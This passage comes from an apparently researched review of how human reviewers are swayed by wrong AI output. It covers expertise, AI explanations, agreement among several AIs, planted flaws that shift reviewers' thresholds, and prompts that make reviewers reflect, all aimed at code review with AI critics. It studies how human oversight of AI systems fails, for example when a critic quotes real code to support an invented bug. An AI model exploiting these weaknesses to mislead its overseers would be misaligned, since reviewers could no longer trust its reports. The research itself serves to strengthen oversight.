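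Planted flaws would also make flaws more common, which should lower reviewers' thresholds. In the earlier example of a reviewer with a d' of 2, the best threshold was about 3.3 when 1% of changes were flawed. If planted flaws raise the base rate to 2%, the best threshold falls to about 2.9. At that threshold, the reviewer catches about 17% of flaws instead of 10%, but also rejects about 16 of every 10,000 sound changes instead of five. This is an improvement only if reviewers would otherwise give too little weight to misses.

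### Why experts resist some wrong marks and not others

Experts usually resist false marks better than novices. In Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study, false marks swayed novices but not specialists, perhaps because the marks fell on loops in blood vessels, harmless widenings and small branches, which specialists in brain imaging know well.

Kim and colleagues had also shown all the readers five correct AI findings beforehand, partly to build trust in the software. This is the opposite of practising with failures, and may have made the novices more willing to defer to the software. Experts can still have reasons to act on a false mark. Two radiologists said they would feel legally obliged to follow up the AI's findings even if they doubted them.

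Other studies also find that experience gives partial protection. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong AI output lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. Seniority was strongly protective in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, but the sample was only 20 residents.

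Experts may lose this advantage when the AI gives reasons. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on questions about tutoring. When a wrong AI label appeared alone, tutors gave the wrong answer 66% of the time and online workers 76%. The two groups did not differ significantly when the AI explained its answer in text, or when they had no AI help. The tutors' greater resistance to bare labels therefore did not simply come from knowing more answers. AI critics normally explain their objections, so this result is worrying for code review.

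A radiologist can also be excellent at recognising cancer without knowing which cancers the software tends to leave unmarked. This may be why the experienced readers in Taib and colleagues' study coped well with false marks but missed many of the cancers that the AI had missed too. In the British CAD trial, the best readers' performance on difficult cancers even seemed to drop the most.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found the same distinction among teams that answered questions with AI help. A team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using the AI. The best signs of a correct AI answer were an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning, but people relied more on surface features, such as quotations. Reviewers could make the same mistake with a critic that quotes real lines of code to support an invented bug.

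Overall, the teams abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time, but they did so more than 10% of the time when several AIs agreed on a wrong answer. A second critic that repeats the first one's false alarm could therefore make it more convincing, even if both critics share the same weakness.

### Prompts for people who review AI output

Developers can also prompt reviewers to think while they work, so they don't have to remember a warning given at the start. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested this with people reviewing an AI's writing plans and drafts. Three of the five projects contained planted errors. People judged the work most accurately when a prompt asked about the plan's assumptions. "What if" questions led to lower accuracy than no prompt, and combining the two was less effective than the assumptions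 prompt alone.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) also found that reflective questions from the AI made people more likely to follow its correct suggestions and less likely to follow its wrong ones. Showing people the AI's past performance probably made them rely on it more, even when it was wrong. A critic's good track record could have the same effect on a code reviewer.

These experiments concerned an AI's suggestions or its own work, not its criticism of someone else's work. They did not test whether a prompt helps a reviewer find a real flaw after reading a false alarm about another part of the work. An instruction to be careful may not be enough. Dong and colleagues told their experts to verify the AI's output, and the experts still failed to reject 60% of the false criticism.

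Several other measures have been recommended but not tested. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* advises that doctors make their own assessment first, practise with deliberately wrong AI advice, and pause when the AI conflicts with what they see in the patient. Kunar and Watson want health workers to learn when CAD is likely to be wrong. They also suggest that trainees might benefit most from warnings, but they tested only people with no medical training.
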